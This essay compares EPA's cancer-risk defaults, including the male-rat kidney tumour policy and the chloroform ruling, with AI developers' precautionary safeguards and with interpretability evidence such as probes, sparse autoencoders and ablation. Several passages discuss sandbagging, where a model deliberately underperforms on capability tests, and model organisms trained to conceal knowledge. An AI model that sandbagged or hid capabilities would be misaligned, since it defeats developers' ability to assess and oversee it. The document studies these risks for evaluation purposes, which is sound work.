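# Interpretability evidence as grounds for relaxing conservative assumptions about AI risk

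## Cautious defaults and evidence from inside a model

Interpretability research studies how a trained AI model works on the inside. It examines the model's weights, which are numbers learned in training, and its activations, which are numbers the model computes as it turns a prompt into an answer. Most researchers in the field want to understand models better, but some of their methods also produce evidence about whether a particular model is dangerous. That evidence matters most when a developer has assumed a model is dangerous because there is no proof either way.

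Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could help a person with little scientific training make a biological weapon. The test results are ambiguous. The model does better than its predecessor, but the test questions are only a proxy for the real task, and the specialists who tried the model disagree about what they saw. Since the developer cannot rule out the capability, it acts as if the model had it by filtering conversations about biology, tightening security around the weights and restricting who may use the full system. Some weeks later, its interpretability team reports that the internal signals that usually accompany work on dangerous biology do not rise on the hardest test questions. Should the developer lift any of the restrictions?

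Chemical regulators have faced a similar decision for decades. When a chemical gives rats tumours, the regulator assumes that it can do the same to people. The manufacturer may then present evidence about how the tumours arise and argue that people are not at risk. The two situations differ in many ways, but AI developers now have to decide, as those regulators did, what to assume before the evidence is in and who has to prove what to change that assumption.

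### What a default is

A default is the assumption that an assessor uses when evidence is missing or inconclusive. A National Research Council committee gave the idea its standard form in its 1983 report, *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*. The committee separated risk assessment, which uses the known facts to define the health effects of a hazard, from risk management, in which officials weigh those effects against economic, social and political concerns. The two are not fully separate. Assessors repeatedly have to infer the risk to people, for instance when they decide whether to count benign tumours alongside malignant ones or how to convert a rat's dose into a human one. The committee found that policy choices may enter these inferences along with scientific judgement.

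*Inference Guidelines for Risk Assessment*, the chapter on these choices in the National Academies' report, defines a default option as the one that an agency chooses on the basis of risk assessment policy and that "appears to be the best choice in the absence of data to the contrary". Later bodies quote this definition. An agency that adopts a default chooses once for a whole series of chemicals instead of arguing the point again for each one.

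Evidence alone does not determine which default assumption to use, so the choice also requires a policy judgement. A National Academies committee showed this in 1994, when it reviewed how the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) assessed hazardous air pollutants. *Strategies for Improving Risk Assessment* gives the example of EPA's assumption that cancer risk at low doses is proportional to dose, so that a thousandth of the dose carries a thousandth of the risk. EPA did not claim to know this. The committee traced the assumption to two scientific conclusions and a policy judgement. The scientific conclusions were that the linear model had substantial support, with no rival strong enough to displace it for most carcinogens, and that it was more cautious than most plausible rivals. The policy judgement was that an agency unsure which model is right should choose a cautious one. New data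 could challenge the scientific conclusions, but no experiment could refute the policy judgement, because it concerns which mistake an agency would rather make.

The committee's members disagreed about that judgement. Adam Finkel argued for "plausible conservatism", meaning the use of models that have scientific support and are unlikely to badly understate the risk. Roger McClellan and Warner North wanted assessments to reflect current scientific understanding. The National Academies printed both positions as appendices and recommended neither, reasoning that the choice ultimately depends on policy.

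Risk assessors use defaults when they do not know which theory is correct, such as whether a chemical has a safe dose at all. The National Academies committee called this model uncertainty and warned that any probability attached to it is likely to be subjective. It differs from uncertainty about a quantity, such as how much of the chemical a factory emits, which an assessor can measure or put a range on. Whether an AI model has a capability that it did not show in a test looks more like model uncertainty than uncertainty about a quantity.

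Both committees preferred standing assumptions to judging every chemical on its own merits. The 1994 committee feared that without them, officials might choose their models according to whether regulating a substance looked politically feasible. The National Academies committee of 1983 had recommended uniform guidelines partly so that companies could anticipate what the government would do. It also wanted the guidelines to leave room for unusual evidence in particular cases, and federal agencies had already differed widely on what evidence to require. Around 1980, two sets of guidelines both counted benign tumours in animals as a sign that a chemical could cause cancer. The Interagency Regulatory Liaison Group, a joint effort of four agencies, would set this inference aside on "definitive evidence", a phrase it did not define. According to the National Academies committee, the Occupational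 Safety and Health Administration would consider the argument against it only if a manufacturer provided at least two well-conducted studies in each of two mammal species, lasting the animals' full lifetimes, made the tissue slides available, and showed that every tumour was either of a type known not to turn malignant or still benign when observed.

Under the second rule, a manufacturer knows exactly what evidence to provide, though good evidence of an unforeseen kind may not qualify. Almost any evidence may qualify under the first rule, but nobody can say in advance what will.

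### The two cancer defaults

Under its *Guidelines for Carcinogen Risk Assessment* (2005), EPA generally assumes that tumours in animals are relevant to people and that cancer risk is linear at low doses. It makes these assumptions when it lacks good enough information about a chemical's mode of action, which is the sequence of observable biological steps that leads to a tumour.

The animal default exists because human data are scarce. Few chemicals have caused enough cancers in people for epidemiologists to measure, so assessors rely on studies of laboratory animals. Without some assumption about how animal results apply to people, an assessor with only rat data could conclude nothing about human risk.

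The linear default bridges a different gap. Laboratories give animals high doses, while most people meet a chemical at low ones. EPA first finds a "point of departure", a dose near the bottom of the range that the experiment covered, and generally takes the lower 95 per cent confidence limit on that dose. It then draws a straight line from there down to zero dose and zero response. If *D* is the point of departure and *R* the extra risk at that dose, the estimated risk at any lower dose *d* is

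risk(*d*) = *R* × (*d* / *D*).

Suppose that, after conversion to human terms, a dose of 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day carries an extra cancer risk of 10 per cent. For someone who takes in a thousandth of that dose, 0.01 milligrams per kilogram per day, straight-line extrapolation puts the extra risk at a thousandth as much, or 1 in 10,000, and the risk reaches zero only when the dose does. If the chemical does nothing below some threshold, this person's true extra risk could be zero, and the regulator may be imposing costs for no benefit. The idea that no dose is safe gained ground in the 1950s, during the debate over radioactive fallout from weapons tests. According to the National Academies, evidence then accumulated that it might also hold for chemicals.

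The 2005 guidelines also changed the order of work. Assessors used to start with the default and ask whether new science justified a departure. EPA now starts with a critical analysis of everything known about the chemical and uses a default where information is missing or inadequate. The change may be smaller than it sounds, since weak evidence can lead back to the default under either order. EPA's treatment of evenly balanced evidence is more useful for the comparison with AI. Where the evidence fits both the default and a biologically based alternative, the assessor carries both through the assessment and describes both to the official who has to decide.

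### Models that a developer cannot clear

AI development has something close to a default, although developers seldom use the word. The clearest documented case is from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its Responsible Scaling Policy in force in May 2025 set capability thresholds and tied them to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Level (ASL) standards. A model crossed one of these thresholds if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The higher standard applied to any model that had reached a threshold and, as Anthropic explained when it announced the safeguards, to any model that the company had not yet determined to be sufficiently far below one. The rule is a default because an unfinished assessment was enough to trigger the safeguards.

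Two releases in 2025 illustrate the rule. In February, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet under the baseline standard, ASL-2, after finding that the model was far enough below the weapons threshold. In May, it released Claude Opus 4 under the stricter ASL-3 as a precaution. The new model clearly outperformed its predecessor on some proxy tasks for weapons work, and some outside testers reported that its behavior was qualitatively different from anything they had tried before. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic wrote that it "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3 and was still evaluating whether the model required it. In the same decision, the company found that Opus 4 did not require the still stricter ASL-4.

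Safeguards adopted as a precaution are likely to be easier to relax than safeguards based on a finding that the model is dangerous. To relax precautionary safeguards, the developer has to supply the missing finding that the model does not need them, whereas a developer that has already found the model dangerous has to show that the finding was mistaken or that the model has changed. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust Opus 4's protections if it concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold.

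Anthropic had reasons to want to rebut the cautious default, because maintaining it had drawbacks. Separate classifier models screened users' inputs and Opus 4's outputs. These classifiers sometimes blocked legitimate requests and moderately increased computing costs. Anthropic also described more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, including a limit on how fast data could leave its secure systems.

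The parallel with chemicals is only partial. A proxy task in virology serves much the same purpose as a rat study. In both, the assessor measures a substitute because measuring the real thing would be unethical or impossible, then assumes that the result carries over. The linear default has a loose counterpart at best, because there is no scale of dangerous capability on which to plot a line. The institutions also differ. EPA is a public agency that submits its departures from defaults to outside scientific reviewers, whereas Anthropic both wrote the rule and made the determination for Claude Opus 4, with outside experts contributing tests and advice.

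### Why a developer would look inside

A developer can use a safety case to argue that a model is safe enough to release. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". It takes this definition from a British military standard, Defence Standard 00-56. Because the claim is limited to a given application and environment, a safety case for a chatbot does not automatically cover the same model when it runs unattended inside a company's software.

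The simplest safety case is that the model is not capable of the harm. In 2024 AISI thought this was enough for severe risks such as an irreversible loss of human control, because models at the time lacked the necessary abilities. The argument weakens as models improve, and it can fail if the developer is unsure what the model can do. In safety-case sketches written before it had defined ASL-4, Anthropic imagined a developer who cannot rule out that its model has a catastrophic capability, or that the model can underperform on purpose in tests (sandbagging). Anthropic called these "presumed" abilities, and the developer has to argue as though the model had them.

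Behavioural tests are much weaker evidence when a model might be sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. A low score on a weapons test could come from an incapable model or from a capable one that is sandbagging. The developer therefore needs evidence that does not depend on the model's cooperation. Activations are a candidate because the model has to compute them whatever answer it gives.

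### Probes, features and circuits

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, which the layer updates and passes to the next. Nobody designs what the numbers mean, so interpretability researchers try to find out.

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that takes an activation vector as input and estimates whether some property is present. Suppose the developer from the opening example wants a probe for one dangerous topic, the modification of a virus so that it spreads more easily. The team collects a thousand passages on that topic and a thousand on ordinary microbiology, runs them all through the model, and records the activation vector *h* at one middle layer for the last token of each passage. It then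 fits a set of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

comes out near 1 for the dangerous passages and near 0 for the rest. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The team tries the probe on passages that it held back from the fitting, picks a cut-off for *p*, and has a detector that costs almost nothing to run.

A good score on the held-back passages shows that the activations contain the information and that a simple formula can extract it, but the model may not use it. The probe may not even be tracking the intended property. If most of the dangerous passages named the same few viruses, the probe may have learned the names. It will then flag a harmless passage about a vaccine that names one of those viruses and miss a dangerous passage that avoids the names.

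With a probe, the team chooses the property in advance. A sparse autoencoder lets researchers look for properties that they did not think to list. It is a second, smaller network that converts each activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero, and then rebuilds the original vector from that list. Training penalises it both for rebuilding badly and for using too many non-zero entries:

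loss = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σ|*f*ᵢ|

Here *ĥ* is the rebuilt vector, the *f*ᵢ are the entries in the long list, and λ sets the weight of the penalty for non-zero entries. Each entry corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Researchers call a direction a feature when it seems to represent a recognisable concept. One entry might be active on text about viral transmission, another on requests for step-by-step instructions. A person or another model then labels each entry by examining the texts on which it is active, and the label can be wrong or too broad.

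Researchers make a more ambitious claim when they propose a circuit, a set of connected components inside the model, as the explanation of a behaviour. In the virus example, some components might recognise the organism, others might retrieve a laboratory method, and others might combine the two into a plan.

Probes and features give correlations, which researchers test by intervening on the model's activations. In steering, they replace the activation vector *h* with *h* + α*u* while the model runs, where *u* is a unit vector in the chosen direction and α sets the strength. In ablation, they remove the direction by replacing *h* with *h* − (*h* · *u*)*u*. If the team ablates the direction that its virus probe found and the model still answers hard virology questions just as well, the answers did not depend on what the probe was reading. If the virology answers get much worse while performance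 on other subjects stays the same, the direction probably plays some part in producing them.

Reading a signal in a model's activations that shows it is dealing with a topic is still far from explaining a mechanism. An explanation requires knowing which steps produce the behaviour, in what order, and what happens when one of them fails. A monitor that interrupts suspicious conversations may only need to read a signal. A developer who wants to argue that a model cannot do something needs more, because the argument has to cover routes on which the signal never appears. It is an open question how much more, but chemical regulators do not insist on every detail. EPA builds its guidelines around a chemical's "mode of action", which is less detailed than its "mechanism of action", an account that often reaches down to individual molecules.

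Researchers also need cases where they already know the answer, so they build model organisms, which are models they deliberately train to have a harmful or hidden property. The virus team could teach a copy of its model the dangerous material, train that copy to answer test questions as if it didn't know the material, and see whether the probe still responds.

In Anthropic's sketch of an interpretability-based safety case, an imagined developer trains sparse autoencoders on every layer and picks out features connected with deception and malign planning. To check for sandbagging, it runs each capability test twice, once after telling the model that it is in unmonitored use with a real person and once after telling it that this is an evaluation. Each time, it steers features associated with treating a statement as true, so that the model behaves as if the preface were correct. If scores are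 no higher in the supposedly unmonitored condition, that is evidence against sandbagging. The developer then validates the features on three model organisms, where they activate in every instance of bad behaviour and switching them off prevents it. Nobody had run these experiments, and Anthropic described the results as hypothetical and optimistic. It also judged that none of the sketches in the post fully dealt with the risk of sabotage.

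The flat signal in the opening example is harder to use than any of the imagined results, because it is a failure to find something. AISI noted that when a red team, a group hired to break a system's defences, fails to do so, the failure supports safety only if there are separate grounds for thinking that the team was capable and well motivated. For a probe, those grounds would be a record of how many model organisms with the dangerous knowledge it flagged and how many it missed. Without such a record, the developer cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or the probe cannot detect it. EPA's guidelines allow a default in the equivalent situation, where information about a chemical exists but is found to be inadequate.

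## How chemical regulators let mechanism evidence displace a default

A manufacturer that wants EPA to give up a cautious assumption has to explain how its chemical causes tumours in a way that gives EPA reason to think the assumption is wrong. EPA's 2005 cancer guidelines include a framework for judging such explanations. A good explanation can displace either of the two cancer defaults. If the process that gives rats tumours cannot take place in people, the assessor stops counting those tumours as evidence of human risk. If it can take place in people but only at high doses, the assessor still treats the chemical as a possible cause of cancer but stops extrapolating risk in a straight line down to zero dose. EPA has accepted the first kind of argument for some chemicals that give male rats kidney tumours, and the second for chloroform in drinking water.

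### Naming the key events

The explanation begins with a list of key events. EPA defines a key event as "an empirically observable precursor step" that is either necessary to the mode of action or a biological marker of a necessary step. Suppose a solvent gives mice liver tumours. Its manufacturer proposes that the solvent kills liver cells, that the surviving cells divide to replace them, and that months of extra division give DNA copying errors more chances to start a tumour. The key events are cell death and extra cell division. The manufacturer has to define a measure for each, perhaps the level of a liver enzyme in the blood and the share of cells that are dividing, and use those measures consistently in its experiments.

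A mode of action doesn't have to be described at the molecular level, so observations of cells, tissues and organs can be enough. But EPA expects a separate analysis for each part of the body where tumours appear, because a chemical can act differently in the liver and the kidney. If the solvent also gives mice lung tumours, the liver explanation may not cover them, so they need their own assessment.

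### Showing that the events cause the tumours

Some events that accompany tumours may have nothing to do with causing them. To identify the causes, EPA adapted considerations that Austin Bradford Hill, a British medical statistician, published in 1965 to help epidemiologists decide whether an association is causal. EPA applies his reasoning, which he intended for studies of human populations, to laboratory experiments.

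The assessor looks at how strong, consistent and specific the association is. For the solvent, the assessor checks whether cell death rises significantly in the groups of mice that get tumours, whether independent laboratories find the same link, and whether the solvent does anything else that could cause cancer. EPA considers that repeating a similar experiment generally adds little to the original evidence. It gives more credit to experiments with different designs because they are less likely to share a hidden bias.

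If cell death causes the tumours, it should also appear at the doses that produce them, or at lower ones. A solvent that causes tumours at 10 milligrams per kilogram but kills cells only above 50 must cause them in some other way at the lower dose. But matching doses are weak evidence by themselves. Most of a chemical's effects on an animal increase with dose, so a harmless side effect can track the tumours as closely as the true cause does. EPA compares this to confounding in epidemiology, where two things are correlated because both depend on a third.

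The proposed cause must also come before the tumours. Experimenters can check this by examining some of the animals partway through a two-year study, before tumours have formed. The assessor then asks whether the explanation fits what biologists know about cancer in general, what related chemicals do, and what other studies of the same chemical have found. For example, if the solvent kills liver cells, ordinary toxicity studies should have found liver damage.

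The most persuasive experiments interfere with the process. A researcher might give the mice a drug that protects their liver cells, or stop the dosing and let the cells recover, and then count tumours. EPA says an experiment provides "very strong support" for the mode of action if interrupting the key events suppresses tumours or enhancing those events increases tumours. It uses no wording as strong for the other considerations. A protective drug changes the suspected cause while the dose stays the same, which helps researchers distinguish the cause from an event that merely rises with the dose. Interpretability researchers use the same logic when they ablate a direction in a model's activations and check whether its behaviour changes.

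A rebuttal can succeed without a blocking study. In *U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's revised guidelines for carcinogen risk assessment*, Wiltse and Dellarco (2000) described an earlier version of the framework from inside the agency. They called blocking studies particularly important but not necessary. Sometimes no one knows how to block an event without also harming the animal in other ways.

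### Other modes of action and human relevance

Good evidence that a chemical causes tumours in one way does not rule out another. The chemical may act mainly by killing cells at high doses and mainly by damaging DNA at lower doses, where few cells die. Because laboratories use high doses, their experiments could show the cell killing clearly and barely detect the DNA damage, which is what would matter for people drinking small amounts in their water. EPA therefore asks for a separate analysis of each mode of action supported by some evidence.

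It also warns that one explanation may have more evidence than another because more money was spent studying it. A manufacturer has good reason to fund studies of an explanation that would justify relaxing the rules but little reason to fund studies of a rival, so thin evidence for the rival may mean that nobody looked for it.

Ruling out one dangerous process is not enough either. Suppose the manufacturer proves that its solvent does not react with DNA but cannot say what causes the tumours. Wiltse and Dellarco explain that EPA would still use its straight-line default, as a policy choice to protect public health. The manufacturer also needs evidence for a different mode of action. An AI developer is in a similar position if it shows that a model lacks one suspicious signal but cannot say how the model produces its answers.

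If the explanation holds in animals, the assessor compares each key event with human biology. People may lack the enzyme that turns a chemical into its harmful form, or their enzyme may work more slowly. At this stage, EPA asks whether the process can happen in people at all, and it considers their likely exposure to the chemical later.

The assessor has to consider everyone, not only the average adult. Some processes might operate mainly in people who already have a hormonal imbalance. Conclusions about children generally depend on inference, because the studies behind a mode of action usually use mature animals. If the evidence suggests that a group is vulnerable, EPA may calculate a separate risk for it.

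International bodies have built similar procedures. According to Wiltse and Dellarco, the World Health Organization was adopting the same framework for its pesticide assessments. The International Programme on Chemical Safety (IPCS), which WHO runs with two other United Nations agencies, went further on human relevance. Under the version it published in 2006, the assessor first decides whether the evidence establishes a mode of action in animals. If it does, the assessor asks whether a fundamental difference in biology makes it reasonable to exclude the same process in people. If not, the assessor asks whether differences in degree, such as how fast each species breaks down the chemical, are large enough to exclude it. The assessor treats the animal tumours as relevant to people by default, unless the evidence establishes a mode of action and one of these differences justifies excluding it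 in people.

### Judgement without a checklist

When EPA proposed new guidelines in 1996, the most frequent comment was a request for more specific directions on how to evaluate a mode of action. EPA responded with a framework but described it as "neither a checklist nor a list of required criteria". The assessor weighs the evidence as a whole, and the amount needed can vary with the purpose of the assessment.

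As with the earlier standard of "definitive evidence", manufacturers cannot tell in advance how much evidence will meet this one. The EPA Science Advisory Board, a panel of outside experts, reviewed a 1999 draft of the framework and asked the agency to explain more fully what it meant by "sufficient" information. The final text still leaves that to scientific judgement. People have continued to argue over how much evidence should be enough, notably in the long dispute about formaldehyde. EPA can, however, require specific observations for a given mode of action. For example, a manufacturer that attributes tumours to disturbed thyroid hormones may have to provide measurements of those hormones.

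A quick screening assessment may rest almost entirely on defaults. A full assessment starts from the evidence, but EPA still generally advises against the less cautious nonlinear methods unless someone has established the chemical's mode of action. Even then, EPA may keep the linear method if people already take in amounts close to those that trigger the key events, since any addition could then raise the risk.

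In 2005 the EPA noted that it and other bodies had so far applied the framework to only a limited number of cases. It expected further cases to show the framework's strengths and weaknesses.

### What the choice of method changes

The choice between the two methods can change the permitted dose by a large factor. Suppose that the invented solvent has the same starting point as the earlier example, an extra risk of 10 per cent at 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day. An agency that wants to hold the extra risk to one in a million works back along the straight line. With *D* again as the point of departure and *R* as the risk there,

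*d* = *D* × (target risk / *R*) = 10 × (0.000001 / 0.1) = 0.0001 milligrams per kilogram per day.

Now suppose that the manufacturer establishes that the solvent causes tumours only by killing cells, and that low doses kill none. The agency can divide the starting dose by an uncertainty factor instead. With a factor of 1,000,

*d* = 10 / 1,000 = 0.01 milligrams per kilogram per day.

For a 70-kilogram adult, the first dose is 0.007 milligrams a day and the second is 0.7 milligrams, a hundred times as much.

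In this example the factor of 1,000 is the product of three tens. One allows for people being more sensitive than mice, one for differences among people, and one for starting from a dose that already causes tumours. Wiltse and Dellarco describe default factors of at least ten for the first two. In a real case, the agency might start from an early key event such as cell death instead of tumours. If cell death begins at a lower dose, the permitted dose would also be lower.

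The hundredfold gap also depends on how much risk the agency will tolerate. On the straight line, a dose of 0.01 milligrams per kilogram carries a risk of 1 in 10,000, so an agency that accepted this risk would arrive at the same dose by either method. The mechanism evidence justifies switching methods, but policy choices determine how much difference the switch makes.

EPA could not determine from tumour counts alone which method was right, so it had to rely on the evidence about cell death. A standard animal study has about 50 animals in each group and can generally support estimates of extra risk only down to 1 to 10 per cent. Both methods produce doses far below those at which such a study could estimate the risk. A study that finds no extra tumours at a low dose may have too few animals to reveal them, which is why EPA usually calls the response "nonlinear" and avoids claiming a true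 threshold.

The threshold method also has a practical drawback, because it yields one dose that the agency considers safe and no estimate of the risk above or below it. Officials who want to compare the costs and benefits of a stricter rule may have less of the information they need after a successful rebuttal of the default than before it.

### Kidney tumours in male rats

Unleaded petrol causes kidney tumours in male rats but not in female rats or in mice of either sex. Several other chemicals show the same pattern. Under the default, regulators would have treated the tumours as evidence of a risk to people, but the pattern suggested that something specific to male rats caused them.

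The explanation centres on alpha-2u-globulin, a small protein that the male rat's liver makes under the influence of male hormones. *Streptozotocin induces alpha-2u globulin nephropathy in male rats during diabetic kidney disease* describes how the kidney filters this protein out of the blood and cells in its tubules reabsorb part of it. The protein lingers in those cells because it resists the enzymes that normally digest it. Some chemicals make the buildup worse. *Binding of Ochratoxin A to a Urinary Globulin* explains that limonene fits so tightly into a pocket in the protein that the cells cannot recycle the protein. It then accumulates in visible droplets, cells die, and their neighbours divide to replace them. Continued division helps tumours to develop.

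Several of EPA's considerations favour this account. Hard, Rodgers and colleagues (1993) reported in *Hazard evaluation of chemicals that cause accumulation of alpha 2u-globulin* that the droplets increase with the dose. The NBR rat provides something close to a blocking experiment, because males of this strain lack the protein and do not develop the kidney disease or the tumours when given these chemicals. The argument about people is that they produce no equivalent protein, so the sequence cannot begin.

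In 1991 EPA adopted a policy on when to accept this argument for a particular chemical. It set three criteria:

- Treated male rats have more and larger droplets in the cells of their kidney tubules.
- The protein in those droplets is alpha-2u-globulin.
- The kidneys show other changes that belong to the same sequence of disease.

If the evidence meets all three and the protein accounts for all the kidney tumours, EPA leaves those tumours out of its assessment of human cancer risk. Tumours elsewhere in the body, or in female rats, still count.

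The policy specified what a manufacturer should measure for this mode of action, which the general framework does not do. EPA had already settled the general question of whether the process in rats matters for people, so the review of each new chemical can concentrate on whether that chemical acts in the established way. This saves less work than it might seem. Swenberg (1993), in *α2u-Globulin Nephropathy*, considered the process irrelevant to human risk and one of the best-understood ways chemicals can cause tumours without damaging DNA, but he still wanted regulators to examine chemicals case by case because the quality of the data varied greatly between them.

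IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, reached a similar position. Where human data are inadequate, it considers it prudent to treat a proven animal carcinogen as if it were a risk to people. But it also recognises that some tumours arise through processes that do not operate in people, including these kidney tumours and certain bladder and thyroid tumours in rodents. IARC later reversed a comparable exception for the plasticiser DEHP.

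Critics have questioned whether the build-up of protein causes the tumours or only accompanies them. The protein may instead carry the chemical into the kidney, where the chemical itself does the damage. The NBR rats don't help distinguish these explanations, because a rat without the protein would escape harm under either one. If the protein is only a carrier, a person who has none might still be at risk from any chemical that reached the kidney in some other way. The blocking result shows that the protein is necessary for the tumours in rats, but not what it contributes to them.

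*Binding of Ochratoxin A to a Urinary Globulin* also noted that others had questioned whether the hypothesis applies generally. But regulators have not abandoned it. A recent study of pesticide residues, *Specific effects on kidneys relevant for performing a dietary cumulative risk assessment*, still treats the kidney disease as specific to rats, with no human counterpart.

### Chloroform and the goal of zero

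Chloroform was a test case for the other default. It forms as a by-product when water suppliers use chlorine to kill microbes. National surveys between 1975 and 1981 detected it in most American water systems that drew on surface water. EPA considered it a probable human carcinogen because it caused tumours in rodents.

The Safe Drinking Water Act requires EPA to set a goal for each regulated contaminant, at a level that causes no known or expected harm and leaves an adequate margin of safety. EPA then sets an enforceable limit as close to the goal as is feasible. In 1994 it proposed a goal of zero for chloroform because it had no data to suggest a safe dose, as the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, recounted in *Chlorine Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2000).

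An expert panel organised by the International Life Sciences Institute under EPA's auspices then reviewed the evidence on how chloroform causes tumours, and independent reviewers checked its work. The panel concluded that chloroform probably causes cancer in people above a certain range of doses and probably does not below it. EPA agreed in March 1998, accepting that chloroform causes tumours by killing cells, which the body then replaces, and not by acting on DNA. It calculated that a goal of 600 parts per billion would protect people from cancer, with a thousandfold margin below the highest dose that the animal studies suggested was safe. It proposed a goal of 300 because still lower doses could damage the liver.

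In December 1998 EPA issued its final rule, which returned the goal to zero. EPA still called the basis for a nonlinear approach "well founded", but it wanted to consult its Science Advisory Board before departing from a long-held policy, and the legal deadline for the rule had arrived.

#### How good the evidence was

The EPA Science Advisory Board's *Review of the Draft Chloroform Risk Assessment* (2000) shows how much uncertainty can remain when a default is successfully rebutted. Members of the board's subcommittee, which met in October 1999, agreed that repeated cell death and regrowth precede the liver and kidney tumours in rats and mice and probably help to cause them. Most supported a nonlinear approach.

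Some of the evidence fitted the explanation closely. In one experiment, male mice developed kidney tumours after breathing air with 30 or 90 parts per million of chloroform but not at lower concentrations. Another team repeated the exposure for 90 days and found dying cells and repair in the kidneys at both concentrations that had caused tumours. Chloroform given in corn oil caused liver tumours in mice, while similar daily doses in drinking water did not. Short studies of cell damage correctly predicted which conditions would produce tumours.

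Other evidence was weaker. EPA's explanation required lasting cell damage, but most of the studies of cell division were short, some only two days long. The board found a clear link between lasting damage and tumours over a wide range of doses only in the kidneys of male rats. In one strain of mouse, a cancer study had found kidney tumours at 60 milligrams per kilogram, a dose at which a later study found no sign of toxicity. The cancer study was short and its animals had other diseases, so the conflict may mean little, but tumours without lasting cell damage would contradict EPA's explanation.

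Chloroform does its damage after enzymes in the body convert it into more reactive substances. A study of mice that lacked the main enzyme supported EPA's view that this conversion is critical to the damage. Researchers had not done a cancer study in the same mice. The board pointed out that such a study would be more conclusive, because it would show whether blocking the conversion also prevented the tumours.

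The members disagreed about whether DNA damage contributed to the tumours. Most saw little evidence that it did, but others cited several positive results, including a study in which a high oral dose tripled the number of rat kidney cells with a type of chromosome damage. In its draft, EPA had claimed that other modes of action were well studied and unsupported by the evidence. The EPA Science Advisory Board thought the alternatives had not been rigorously studied and told the agency to name them. The Board also had to assemble much of the key data itself, because EPA had relied on the outside panel's report.

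The board nevertheless found a threshold-style approach "scientifically reasonable" for both organs, and it expected the straight line to substantially overstate the risk of liver tumours at low doses. It called chloroform a relatively simple case. A harder case would be a chemical that consistently shows weak effects on DNA while another process causes nearly all the observable tumours. The board recommended estimating how much risk the weak effects could add at the doses people receive, where no experiment can measure it.

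#### What the court decided

Meanwhile, the Chlorine Chemistry Council, a trade association, had gone to court with other industry petitioners. They argued that EPA had violated its duty under the Act to use the best available, peer-reviewed science by setting a goal of zero after concluding that chloroform had a safe dose. They did not challenge the linear default.

EPA argued that its health goal for chloroform, which nobody enforces, had no practical effect. The judges disagreed, because such goals can influence how thoroughly companies have to clean up contaminated land. At one hazardous waste site, EPA had set a chloroform clean-up target of 6 parts per billion, assuming that any dose carries some risk. The goal it proposed in 1998 was fifty times higher.

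The D.C. Circuit ruled against EPA on 31 March 2000. EPA had argued that a goal above zero would set a major precedent. The court accepted that the result would be new but saw no change in policy, because EPA's proposed guidelines already provided for dropping the linear assumption when the evidence was adequate. The court also rejected EPA's wish to wait for its advisers, reasoning that later evidence can always contradict a scientific conclusion and that Congress had told the agency to use the evidence available at the time. EPA also described the goal as interim and its earlier findings as less than final, but the court dismissed these arguments as "semantic somersaults".

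One of EPA's defences was that it did not yet know how much to change the goal, because it was still reconsidering how much of people's total exposure to chloroform comes from drinking water. Its lawyer conceded that a goal based on science would fall between 70 and 300 parts per billion. The court accepted that this uncertainty might justify choosing 70, but held that it could not justify zero, which lay outside the range. On this reasoning, an agency cannot keep a default unchanged just because it does not know how far to relax it.

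The court held EPA to a scientific conclusion the agency had already accepted, and did not itself find that low doses of chloroform are safe. If EPA had decided that the evidence for cell death was inadequate, the petitioners would have had a much harder case. The decision may even give agencies a reason to delay announcing preliminary findings. It also depended on the Act, because EPA's cancer guidelines are not legally binding. A safety policy that an AI developer writes for itself is more like the guidelines.

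EPA had stopped defending the goal of zero by the time the court ruled. The advisory board released its draft report on 11 February 2000, the day of the oral argument, and EPA then asked the court to cancel the goal. The judges issued an opinion anyway, partly because EPA had not promised to replace the goal with a number above zero. EPA deleted the goal from its regulations on 30 May, in its *Removal of the Maximum Contaminant Level Goal for Chloroform* (2000). The enforceable limit on the group of four by-products that includes chloroform stayed in force.

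In January 2006, more than seven years after accepting that the response to chloroform was nonlinear, EPA set a new goal of 70 parts per billion. This was less than a quarter of what it had proposed in 1998. The goal was lower because EPA had changed its assumption about exposure, not because the biology had become more worrying. It now assumed that drinking water accounts for 20 per cent of a person's exposure to chloroform instead of 80 per cent, so it reserved most of the safe dose for other sources.

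## Stating the presumption and the finding that would answer it

EPA's cancer defaults are specific enough to rebut with evidence. One concerns whether animal tumours matter for people and the other concerns risk at low doses, so a manufacturer can design studies to address each. AI developers often start from something vaguer, such as the statement that they cannot rule out danger from a model. This could mean that the model contains the knowledge needed to make a weapon, that it conceals knowledge, or that it would cause harm without being instructed to. Evidence against one of these may have no bearing on the others.

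*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, for instance that the model cannot perform a particular harmful task. Evidence establishes facts, such as test results. The argument is the rule that connects the two, and it is usually the weakest part when the evidence comes from inside a model. For example, a team may want to claim that its model cannot design a more transmissible virus because a probe detected nothing, but it still has to explain why that result implies the model lacks the ability. The paper lists mechanistic evidence as one of seven families of evidence that a safety case can use. It also describes the internal mechanisms of large neural networks as "not interpretable in causal or mechanistic terms", which, taken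 literally, would leave developers of the largest models with little mechanistic evidence to offer.

### Three presumptions about one model

The developer whose virology tests gave ambiguous results might presume that the model has the knowledge or skill to help someone make a dangerous virus. To answer that presumption, the interpretability team would need to know what the task requires, perhaps a choice of organism, a laboratory method and the right order of steps. It would then have to show that the model lacks something essential to the task. The gap would have to persist when the team reworded the questions or trained the model further on similar ones. The team's method would also need a record of finding the same knowledge in AI model organisms.

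The flat signal in the opening example does not answer this presumption. The signals that usually accompany dangerous biology did not rise on the hardest questions, but the model may process those questions as ordinary microbiology and still answer them. A strong internal refusal signal does not answer the presumption either, because a model that declines to discuss a topic may know a great deal about it, and someone who stole the weights might be able to train the refusal away.

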